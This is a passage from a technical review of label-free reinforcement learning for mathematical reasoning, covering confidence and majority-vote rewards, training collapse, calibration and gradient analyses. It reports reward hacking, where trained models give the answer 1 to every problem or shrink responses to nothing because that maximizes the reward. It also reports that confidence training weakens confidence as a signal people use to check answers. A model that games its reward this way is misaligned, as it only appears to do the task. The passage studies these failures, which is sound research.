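If brevity can produce early gains, a reward for brevity alone should produce them too. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* while looking for ways to fit a model's reasoning into about 4,000 tokens. One reward was −T/T_max, where T is the response length and T_max is the limit. The other was the negative of the total entropy, which penalizes both length and uncertainty. Neither reward used correct answers, although the researchers used them to choose the best checkpoint from each run. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks,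 in percent.

| Model | Before | True answers | Length penalty | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9 | 26.4 | Collapsed | 26.2 |

For both Qwen models, training with the length penalty did slightly better than training on true answers, even though the penalty doesn't measure whether a response is right or how confident the model is. This happened because the untrained models rarely finished their responses. On the 2024 AIME, 98.3% of Qwen3-8B's 240 responses hit the length limit before training. Only four finished, and three of those were right, for an accuracy of 1.25%. At its best checkpoint under the length penalty, 47.1% hit the limit and accuracy was 42.9%. About 127 responses finished and about 103 of those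 were right, so the share of finished responses that were right had hardly changed.

This makes early gains from confidence rewards harder to interpret. When a tight length limit cuts off many responses, a plain length penalty can also raise accuracy, so higher accuracy doesn't show that confidence identified the correct responses.

The gains did not last, because both rewards are highest for a response with almost no content. In another run with the length penalty, Qwen3-8B rose from 2.1% to 38.75% on the 2024 AIME by step 165, then fell to zero by step 180. The main runs gave extra weight to tokens in short responses, but this run weighted all tokens equally, so the extra weight cannot be the only cause of the collapse. Models that were better at mathematics before training generally took longer to collapse, but this comparison covers only four models.

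Zhang, Cheng and Chu also checked whether the collapse showed up in the model's token entropies. They sorted tokens into two or three groups by how their entropy changed during training, then plotted each response as a point whose coordinates were its average entropies in the groups. Every five steps, they measured the size of the smallest convex region containing all the points so far. In most runs the region grew suddenly as accuracy fell, and in the rest it did so afterwards, so this growth can help describe a collapse but gives no advance warning.

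### Confidence as a warning signal

People can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, as long as wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence. Training on confidence could weaken this signal by raising the model's confidence in every answer.

The most favourable evidence comes from RLSF. Van Niekerk and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives this error in percentage points, before training and after RLSF with PPO or DPO.

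| Model | Test | Before | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (distilled) | MultiArith | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (distilled) | GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC Easy | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2 | CommonsenseQA | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |

The error fell in four of six cases with PPO but in only one with DPO. The largest improvement was for Gemma on ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions. Gemma was already right 97% of the time, so its 16-point error must have come mostly from underconfidence, and raising its confidence was the right correction. The improvement for Phi-2 is less informative because its accuracy rose by 6.7 points, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if its confidence stayed the same.

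RLSF also gives the model less opportunity to inflate its own score, because a frozen copy of the starting model ranks the responses. The model being trained can't raise its reward by becoming more confident, as it can with Intuitor or RENT.

Training with true answers can also cause overconfidence. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks kept its confidence close to its accuracy, while GRPO and DPO made the model overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding whole responses for being correct causes this overconfidence. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO narrowed the gap between the average probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to its right and wrong responses.

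The damage appears to be greater when confidence is itself the reward. Jin and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem from models trained for 105 steps, and measured how often a correct program had higher confidence than an incorrect one. Confidence distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones less well after training on any of the four confidence rewards than after training on test results. Confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found much the same in image recognition, where minimizing entropy lowered it by an average of 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for incorrect ones.

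A confidence threshold chosen before training on confidence would therefore let more wrong answers through afterwards. Screening the trained model's answers by confidence would require a new threshold, set using problems with known answers. Even then, it would catch fewer errors than the same kind of check on a model trained with test results.

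## How does training on agreement go wrong?

A model can raise the majority reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not it is correct. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common, and the next vote becomes more likely to pick it again.

### How a wrong majority grows

In the earlier example, the model gave one wrong answer on 40% of its attempts and the correct answer on 35%, and the correct answer won about 36% of votes among eight responses. If the wrong answer wins the first vote, one exact step with β = 1 cuts the correct answer's chance of winning the next vote to about 5%.

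On a single problem, the loop ends with the model giving one answer every time, as the convergence theorem of He and colleagues predicts. But updates on one problem also affect the others, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, show how this can spread one answer to all of them. In their simplified model, the score of answer k on problem x is

w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here h(x) is the network's internal state just before the answer, w_k is a set of weights for answer k, and b_k is a bias that makes answer k more or less likely on every problem. GRPO changes b_k in proportion to the summed advantages of the rollouts that gave answer k, divided by the group size. In the earlier group of eight, where 15 beats 12 by four votes to three, the changes are proportional to +0.5 for 15, −0.375 for 12 and −0.125 for 20. An unusual answer such as 4,046 may win the vote on only one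 problem in the dataset, but an answer that wins on many problems has its bias raised many times, which makes it more likely on every problem and helps it win more votes.

A model that has collapsed in this way is unlikely to recover. Unanimous rollouts produce no update, and a single correct response among eight gets the largest penalty possible in a group of that size. The analysis explains why a lead can grow and why a collapse lasts, but it doesn't prove that every run collapses, because training also lowers an answer's probability on each problem where it loses the vote.

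### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which uses the same majority reward as TTRL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, using 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem, and measured accuracy on separate problems from the AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. One of their three training sets was DAPO, drawn mainly from a competition mathematics website.

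| Training set | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | Similar to training with true answers |
| MATH | 12,000 | Similar to training with true answers, but collapsed after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | Peaked at 75% of the accuracy reached with true answers, then collapsed |

With each of the training sets, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's. On DAPO, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps, about halfway through the first pass over the data. When accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with a few unrelated tokens and the answer 1, in one case the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

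Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is optimal under the majority reward. Giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, just as solving every problem would, and is much easier to learn. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without specialized mathematical training, also collapsed on DAPO.

They tried three ways to avoid the collapse. The simplest was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a labelled 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small labelled set was enough to choose a good stopping point.

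Another approach was to use the starting model's votes as fixed labels throughout training. This gave similar accuracy to SRT and was much more stable. With fixed labels, a model that always answers 1 earns no reward on a problem labelled 12. But fixed labels can still be wrong, and accuracy still fell to zero with them in the earlier single-vote test by He and colleagues.

The last was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or, without labels, by how often it gave its most common answer. Accuracy was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers, and the model did not collapse in three passes, which take about as many steps as one pass over the full dataset. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still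 cause a collapse.

### Why the answer can change without the reasoning

Ye and colleagues measured a similar collapse in more detail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Their reward added one point for putting an answer in the required box, so the maximum was 2. As the model collapsed, its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, it answered 1 to nearly every problem, and this accounts for the remaining accuracy because 1 is the correct answer to about 2.4% of them.

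Two different models, trained on different problems, both settled on the answer 1. Neither paper explains why. A small whole number is a plausible answer to many problems, so 1 may have received more votes than any other answer early in training.

The two collapses affected the reasoning differently. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the model had to find the vertical asymptotes of (5x² − 9)/(3x² + 5x + 2) and add their x-values. It correctly found −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer. The KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply on the answer tokens but much more slowly on the reasoning.

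The KL penalty may have encouraged this pattern. It adds up the changes over all tokens, so it penalizes changing a short answer much less than changing hundreds of reasoning tokens. Ye and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.005, five times the weight in the SRT runs, where the reasoning also turned to nonsense. The larger weight could explain the difference, although the models and training algorithms differed too.

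### Masking the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues propose outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) as a remedy. It still computes each response's reward from its final answer, but it sets the gradient to zero on the tokens inside the answer box. The update can make the reasoning that led to a popular answer more likely, but it can't directly raise the probability of the answer itself.

OM-GRPO also changes the reward. Like EMPO, it rewards each response by its answer's share of the votes. It adds votes by showing the model two of its own solutions at a time and asking only for a final answer. Eight responses form 56 ordered pairs, which bring the total to 64 votes without the model having to write 56 more full solutions.

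The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. For baselines that collapsed, it uses the best checkpoint.

| Model | Before | True answers | Majority vote | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 43.3 |

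OM-GRPO came within 0.7 points of training with true answers on all three models. Removing only the mask lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the other changes account for part of the improvement over the majority vote. The mask matters more for stability, because the collapse returned without it. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual gradient, but accuracy gradually declined at half and quickly collapsed at three quarters.

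The stability lasted over ten passes through the data with Qwen3-14B-Base. On 5,000 held-out MATH problems, majority voting raised accuracy from 76.3% to 79.8%, but accuracy then fell to 75.1%. OM-GRPO reached 80.6% and finished at 80.3%. Replacing the vote with a separate model that scores reasoning steps worked less well. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training collapsed within about 40 steps with all three such reward models.

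Ye and colleagues also trained models directly on the questions from five mathematics benchmarks, without the answers. They report a gain of 4.24 points over majority voting for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but this figure averages two measures, single-response accuracy and pass@k (with k from 4 to 16). The averages for each measure are below, in percent.

| Model | Measure | Before | Majority vote | OM-GRPO |
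|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Accuracy | 27.3 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Pass@k | 49.6 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Accuracy | 27.6 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Pass@k | 46.3 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | 29.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@k | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 |

Majority voting raised the Llama model's accuracy by almost six points and lowered its pass@k by more than nine, although the paper describes it as having made the model less accurate. On all three models, OM-GRPO's advantage was larger in pass@k than in accuracy, and on Qwen2.5-7B it had no advantage in accuracy. Its main benefit in these tests was preserving more variety in the models' answers.

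Masking doesn't correct a wrong majority, because OM-GRPO still gives the highest reward to the most common answer and reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Models also often state their answer in the text just before the box, where the mask doesn't apply. Ye and colleagues prove that masking removes the direct gradient on the boxed answer, but updates to the reasoning can still change the answer through the shared parameters. OM-GRPO also takes 59 seconds per step, compared with 38 for majority voting, mostly because of the extra votes.

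### Can better settings prevent the collapse?

He and colleagues tested whether the collapse came from poor settings. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with GRPO, once with the majority reward and once with true answers. Early in training, the majority-reward run matched or beat the true-answer run on all three competition benchmarks. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose reward is the same as it would be with the true answer, also fell.

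They then varied one setting at a time. Each step used 64 problems, so one pass over the data took about 270 steps.

| Setting | Effect with the majority reward |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 were unstable; 1.0 worked best; 1.2 stayed stable longer but had a lower peak |
| Problems per update | With 1, collapse within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| KL penalty | A weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic |
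| Rollouts per problem | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; with 8 or fewer, none in one pass |

He and colleagues attribute the effect of small updates to outdated rewards, as they do for confidence rewards. With one problem per update, the model changes 64 times before it generates new responses. The total number of updates may matter just as much, since 20 such steps contain 1,280 updates and their most stable run collapsed after only about 1,000.

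That run combined the best settings and lasted for nearly four passes over the data, so the tuning delayed the collapse considerably but did not prevent it. This is strong evidence that the settings alone didn't cause the collapse, although it comes from one small model and one large dataset. Training on much smaller datasets can avoid the collapse.

### Wrong favourites and unlucky votes

A majority vote can pick a wrong answer for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate mathematically in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. First, the model's most likely answer may be wrong, so it would win even with unlimited samples. They call this population-majority bias. Second, the model's most likely answer may be correct, but another answer may win by chance in a limited sample. They call any difference between the sample's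 winner and the model's most likely answer finite-rollout variation.

For a problem with two possible answers, let V be the chance that the sampled vote differs from the model's favourite. The chance that the vote is wrong is

- V, if the model favours the correct answer;
- 1 − V, if the model favours the wrong answer.

If the model is right with probability ρ and the vote uses m independent responses, then V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). Adding responses therefore makes the vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

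Suppose the model is right 40% of the time. This differs from one half by 0.1, so the vote over m responses is wrong with probability at least 1 − exp(−0.02m), which is 0.72 for 64 responses and 0.99 for 256. The actual probabilities are higher. The table gives them, with ties broken at random, alongside those for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Responses | Lower bound, model right 40% | Vote wrong, model right 40% | Vote wrong, model right 60% |
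|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 71% | 29% |
| 32 | 47% | 87% | 13% |
| 64 | 72% | 95% | 5% |
| 256 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When the model favours a wrong answer, the majority vote produces a correct label only through sampling noise. A confident wrong majority looks the same in the votes as a confident correct one, so telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a tool that checks the answers.

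The formula describes a model at one moment, but an unlucky vote during training can change the model's most common answer, as in the simulations by Hwang and colleagues. If the model gives the correct answer 52% of the time, a vote among eight responses picks a wrong answer about 46% of the time. When that happens, one exact step with β = 1 cuts the correct answer's share to 28%.

### Why more rollouts can help or hurt

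The same formula helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the AMC questions with 16, 32 or 64 responses per vote, and found that more responses made the labels steadier and the improvement smoother. But He and colleagues found that more rollouts led to earlier collapse.

Voting over more samples improves the labels on problems where the model's most common answer is correct and worsens them on the rest. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time on some two-answer problems and 40% of the time on the others, larger votes improve the labels on the first group and worsen them on the second. The overall effect depends on how many problems are in each group.

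| Problems where the model favours the wrong answer | Wrong labels, 8 votes | Wrong labels, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 68% |

Even in the middle row, where the share of wrong labels stays the same, voting over more responses would change training. With eight responses, a problem whose favourite answer is wrong still gets a correct label 29% of the time, and those updates partly undo the others. With 64, it gets a correct label only 5% of the time, so nearly all the updates push towards the wrong answer.

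He and colleagues also used every rollout in the update, so raising the number of rollouts changed the update as well as the vote. Once the majority's share reaches 90%, eight rollouts all agree 43% of the time, and the update is then zero. With 32 rollouts, this happens only 3% of the time, so training keeps pushing towards full agreement. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training on eight examples per problem regardless of the size of the vote. Their model was also specialized in mathematics and had only 83 questions to learn from, which probably made wrong majorities less damaging.

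With masking in place, Ye and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction from sampling more responses per problem. Using 8, 16 and 64 full responses, without the paired comparisons, gave averages of 34.4%, 34.7% and 34.4%. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, though they suggest that larger samples amplify false consensus. Each step took 54 seconds with eight responses and 272 seconds with 64.

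### Smaller updates after close votes

Wang and colleagues designed a method, PC-Dr.DPO, to limit the damage from unlucky votes. It samples 32 responses per problem, chooses a pseudo-label, and forms eight pairs, each with one response that matches the label and one that doesn't. It then trains on the pairs with a version of DPO that gives each pair a weight proportional to

ν^(1/β), with β = 2κ

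ν is the probability that the current policy, measured against the reference, prefers the matching response, and κ is the share of the 32 responses that gave the most common answer. This β controls the weighting and is not the KL constant. When the vote is close, κ is low, which makes β low. A low β shifts weight towards pairs that the policy already ranks in line with the label. The policy needs little change on those pairs, so the update tends to be smaller.

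The weighting can have only a limited effect at the start of each update. The reference is the policy from the previous step, so ν starts at 0.5 for every pair and all the weights are equal until the policy changes.

After the first step, PC-Dr.DPO chooses the pseudo-label by adding up, for each answer, how much the latest update raised the log-probability of the responses that gave it. It also saves a problem's responses the first time they all agree, and trains on them if a later vote picks a different answer. On MATH500, removing this memory lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 58.4% to 56.3%. Like any reward for agreement, though, the memory can preserve a wrong consensus.

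Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and reported accuracy at the end of training, so a method's early peak did not count if it later collapsed. They report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 cases. Of these 24, it won 18 and tied four, and in the other two all four methods collapsed.

PC-Dr.DPO had its clearest advantage on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.3%, while TTRL lowered it to 10.9%. Every method collapsed in two cases, both on the 2025 AIME, where the starting models had accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%. In the example Wang and colleagues plot, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's pseudo-labels were almost all wrong from the beginning. Its responses came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

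## Why can training on wrong answers still improve a model?

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues implies that if a model settles on the answer that first won the vote for every training problem, it can be no more accurate on those problems than the starting model's vote. Models trained on agreement often exceed this limit. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point to a result from TTRL. Before training, the vote among 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH500, and after training it was right on 85.2%. Single responses from the trained model averaged 83.4%, which also beat the starting model's vote. Zuo and colleagues found the same on the AMC with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. After training, its single responses were more than 20 points more accurate than the starting model's vote among 16.

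On MATH500, the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 problems. Random variation in the votes can change which answer wins, as in the simulations by Hwang and colleagues, but it also makes some right majorities wrong, so it is unlikely to produce a net gain this large. TTRL also takes new votes as the model changes, and a better model gives better pseudo-labels. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that wherever TTRL brought large gains, the accuracy of the majority vote among 16 responses kept rising during training. This feedback can sustain an improvement, but it doesn't explain how a model starts to improve on a problem whose pseudo-label is wrong.

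### Lucky hits

One explanation, from Zuo and colleagues, is that a wrong pseudo-label can still produce correct rewards. A wrong response should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. They call this a "lucky hit".

Suppose the correct answer is 7, and eight responses end in 3, 3, 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 7. The vote picks 3.

| Answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer |
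|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards match on five of the eight responses, so reward accuracy is 5/8 even though the label is wrong. If seven responses had ended in 3 and one in 7, every reward would have been wrong and reward accuracy would have been 0. When the label is wrong, reward accuracy is 1 minus the sum of the share of responses that match the label and the share that are correct, so it stays high when the mistakes are scattered across many different answers.

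Zuo and colleagues measured the accuracy of pseudo-labels and rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME. At the start of training, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's most common answer made up just 16.6% of its responses, so when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong responses still differed from it and correctly earned no reward. They conclude that, paradoxically, a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards.

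The 92% is less impressive than it looks. The model solved about 13% of these problems per attempt before training, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. GRPO learns from the differences between rewards, and in the example those differences favor a wrong answer over the correct one. Each response ending in 3 gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the correct one, get −0.58. With the true answer, the correct response would have received +2.65.

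Lucky hits therefore limit the damage from a wrong label, but they cannot make the correct answer more likely on that problem. They also become rarer as training continues. Once 90% of the responses give 3 as the answer, reward accuracy on the problem is at most 10%.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) draws a related distinction between wrong labels in an answer key. A wrong label is inactive if the model cannot produce that answer, because no response then earns a reward for it. It is active if it matches some of the model's responses, which training then reinforces. A wrong majority answer used as the label is always active, because it comes from the model's own responses.

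Group-relative advantages can make this worse. In the example, the wrong answer won with only two votes, so each of those two responses received a larger advantage than the +1.00 it would have received if four had agreed. Yu, He and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this way of computing advantages can amplify errors in the reward. Most of the errors came from answers with a medium level of agreement, which are common enough to win votes but not common enough to be reliable.

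### Improvement on other problems

If a wrong label can't help on its own problem, the improvement has to come from training on other problems. He et al. tested this with a confidence reward. They chose six MATH500 problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 passes. They then checked its greedy answers to two problems it had not trained on, and both went from wrong to right.

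The two test problems were favourable cases because the model's most confident response to each was usually right in the earlier experiment with 25 problems, where it had learned to solve both. He and colleagues' explanation is that training on any problem makes the model more decisive in general, which corrects its answer to an unseen problem if it was already most confident in the right one. If this explanation is right, the model learned nothing about mathematics from the six wrong answers.

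Their second experiment used the majority reward. From DAPO, they selected 32 problems on which the most common answer among the starting model's 64 responses was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, each label came from a vote among eight responses, so it could occasionally be correct. One or two labels were correct in a few early steps, but after about 100 steps all 32 were wrong. The model's responses came to agree almost completely on these wrong answers, yet the model did not collapse, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME and the AMC rose.

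Lucky hits cannot account for this gain, because they disappear as the responses converge on the wrong label. He et al. suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. When they trained on 32 ordinary DAPO problems, the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps, about half its value with 512 problems. A local change could explain why the model avoided collapse, but not why it improved on the AIME, since some of what it learned must have carried over to new problems. Qwen models can also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so a run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help show how much the votes contributed.

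*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) deliberately replaced a share of the correct answers used in training with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. With up to 30% replaced, test accuracy in most settings stayed close to the accuracy from training on only correct answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems. Llama models generally got worse at 50% too. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers.

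In these runs, the remaining correct answers could make up for the wrong ones. Label-free training also mixes correct and wrong answers, because the vote is right on some problems and wrong on others, but nobody knows which. Whether the right votes outweigh the wrong ones depends on how their effects combine in the model's parameters.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The theory of sharpening described earlier follows one problem at a time. Wilson and colleagues argue that this is the wrong unit, because GRPO adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems and applies the sum to parameters that all the problems share. They compare two updates computed from the same responses, one using the majority vote and the other using the true answers. The vote update can be split into two parts:

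vote update = (1 − s) × true-answer update + M

Here s is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true-answer update that is missing from the vote update. M is the part of the vote update at right angles to the true-answer update. The *misdirection*, R, is the length of M divided by the length of the true-answer update. With a shrinkage of 0.1 and no misdirection, the model moves 90% as far in the right direction, much as if the learning rate were lower. With no shrinkage and a misdirection of 0.5, it moves the full distance in the right direction but also half that distance sideways, so the update is about 27 degrees off course.

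In a large batch, a wrong label has little influence on the model's output for its own problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. With 64 or 128 problems in the batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that problem for two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure was 0.83% with 64 problems.

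The effect on training therefore depends on how the errors from many problems add up. The sum of 100 errors of equal length is 100 times as long as one error if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The true-answer gradients share a direction, so their sum grows faster than the sum of unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

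Wilson and colleagues express this with a measure of coherence, the average cosine between the gradients of two different problems. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Let B be the number of problems in the batch, ε the share with a wrong majority, cₑ the coherence of the errors and cₜ the coherence of the true-answer gradients. If single errors and single true-answer gradients are equally long, then

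R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)cₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)cₜ)

The table gives the misdirection R when 30% of the majorities are wrong and cₜ is 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors (cₑ = 0) | Shared errors (cₑ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

A large enough batch removes the misdirection caused by wrong labels, whatever their share, as long as their errors are unrelated. If the errors are shared, some misdirection remains at any batch size.

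### Do the errors cancel in practice?

Wilson and colleagues computed each response's gradient and compressed it to about 65,000 numbers, which let them calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same responses. In Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems where the majority answer was wrong, the true-answer gradients had a coherence of 0.0066. The coherence of the errors was 0.0002, no higher than the 0.0007 from random rewards, so by this measure the errors had no detectable direction in common.

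They then compared whole updates. Two true-answer updates computed from different problems don't point in exactly the same direction, because most of each problem's gradient is specific to that problem. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.842 between two true-answer updates, 0.831 between two vote updates, and 0.834 between one of each. Dividing 0.834 by the square root of 0.842 × 0.831 corrects for the choice of problems and gives 0.997, an estimate of the cosine between the vote update and the true-answer update in a very large batch.

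Across five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02, with values above 1 reflecting sampling error. The estimates for the two Llama models are less certain. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the cosine could be as low as 0.92, which would put the vote update 23 degrees from the intended direction.

The effect also shows up on the mislabelled problems. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the problems in this comparison. By a linear estimate, the vote update for the whole batch still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them, because the effect of the other problems in the batch outweighed that of the wrong label.

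These measurements leave out 92 of the 256 problems in that batch, on which the responses were either all right or all wrong, because the true answers produce no update for them. The vote also produces no update when every response is right, but when every response is wrong, it still rewards the most common wrong answer. Including these problems left the corrected cosine almost unchanged at 0.985 but raised the misdirection in the batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

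It also lengthened the vote update from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the true-answer update. These figures imply that the vote update's component in the true-answer direction grew from about 1.06 to 1.44 times that length. Rewarding wrong answers to problems the model had failed on every attempt therefore pushed the model further in the true-answer direction.

Part of that shared direction is probably learning to finish a response and put the answer in the required box. In a run with true answers, the share of responses in which the program could not find an answer fell from a third at the first step to 16% by the eighth. Both rewards give such responses 0, so the model can still learn to give an answer at all from a response with a wrong answer. This would fit the early gains from formatting that *No Free Lunch* found with confidence rewards.

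### The pattern of errors matters more than their number

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true-answer rewards in two ways. In the first, they flipped each reward at random with a fixed probability. If that probability is 20%, a correct response receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one receives 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the expected update is 60% as large but in the same direction.

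The other way flipped the same share of rewards by length, giving 0 to the longest correct responses and 1 to the shortest wrong ones. This favours short responses on every problem, so the errors share a direction. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-answer update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the true ones (%) | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
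| Random flips | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8 | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7 | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen response | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.90 |

When about 20% of the rewards were wrong, flipping rewards at random left the update's direction intact, while flipping them by length turned it by more than 70 degrees. When 31% were wrong, flipping by length pointed the update slightly away from the true-answer direction.

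Majority voting did well partly because of lucky hits, where a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 even though the voted answer is also wrong. There were enough of these that only 7.5% of the rewards were wrong. The remaining errors had no shared direction, so they cancelled out.

The reward model is a partial exception to the rule that shared errors are harmful. Its errors were more coherent than those from the length-based flips, yet its corrected cosine was 0.98. The harm from a shared error evidently depends on its size and direction as well as its coherence.

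### How Intuitor scores

Confidence rewards favour the same kind of response on every problem, so their errors are likely to point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured Intuitor's update before training on five models, with and without a correction for response length.

| Model | Intuitor's reward | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.90 | 0.97 |
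| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.76 |

With the correction, the Qwen models stayed fairly close to the true-answer direction, while the Llama models were about 40 degrees off. The Llama models were also the only instruction-tuned ones, so the difference might come from the tuning rather than the model family. The Qwen2.5-7B result suggests that self-certainty can depend heavily on length, even though its formula averages over tokens.

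These cosines predict final accuracy only loosely. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 56.2% on GSM8K and MATH500 before training and 60.4% after training on true answers. It reached 60.0% with Intuitor and 59.1% with the majority vote, so the reward with the worse direction did better, by less than a point. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest cosine, but Wen and colleagues found that Intuitor brought it within a point of labelled training in mathematics. A cosine measured before training describes the first step, and the direction can change after that.

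### From one step to a whole run

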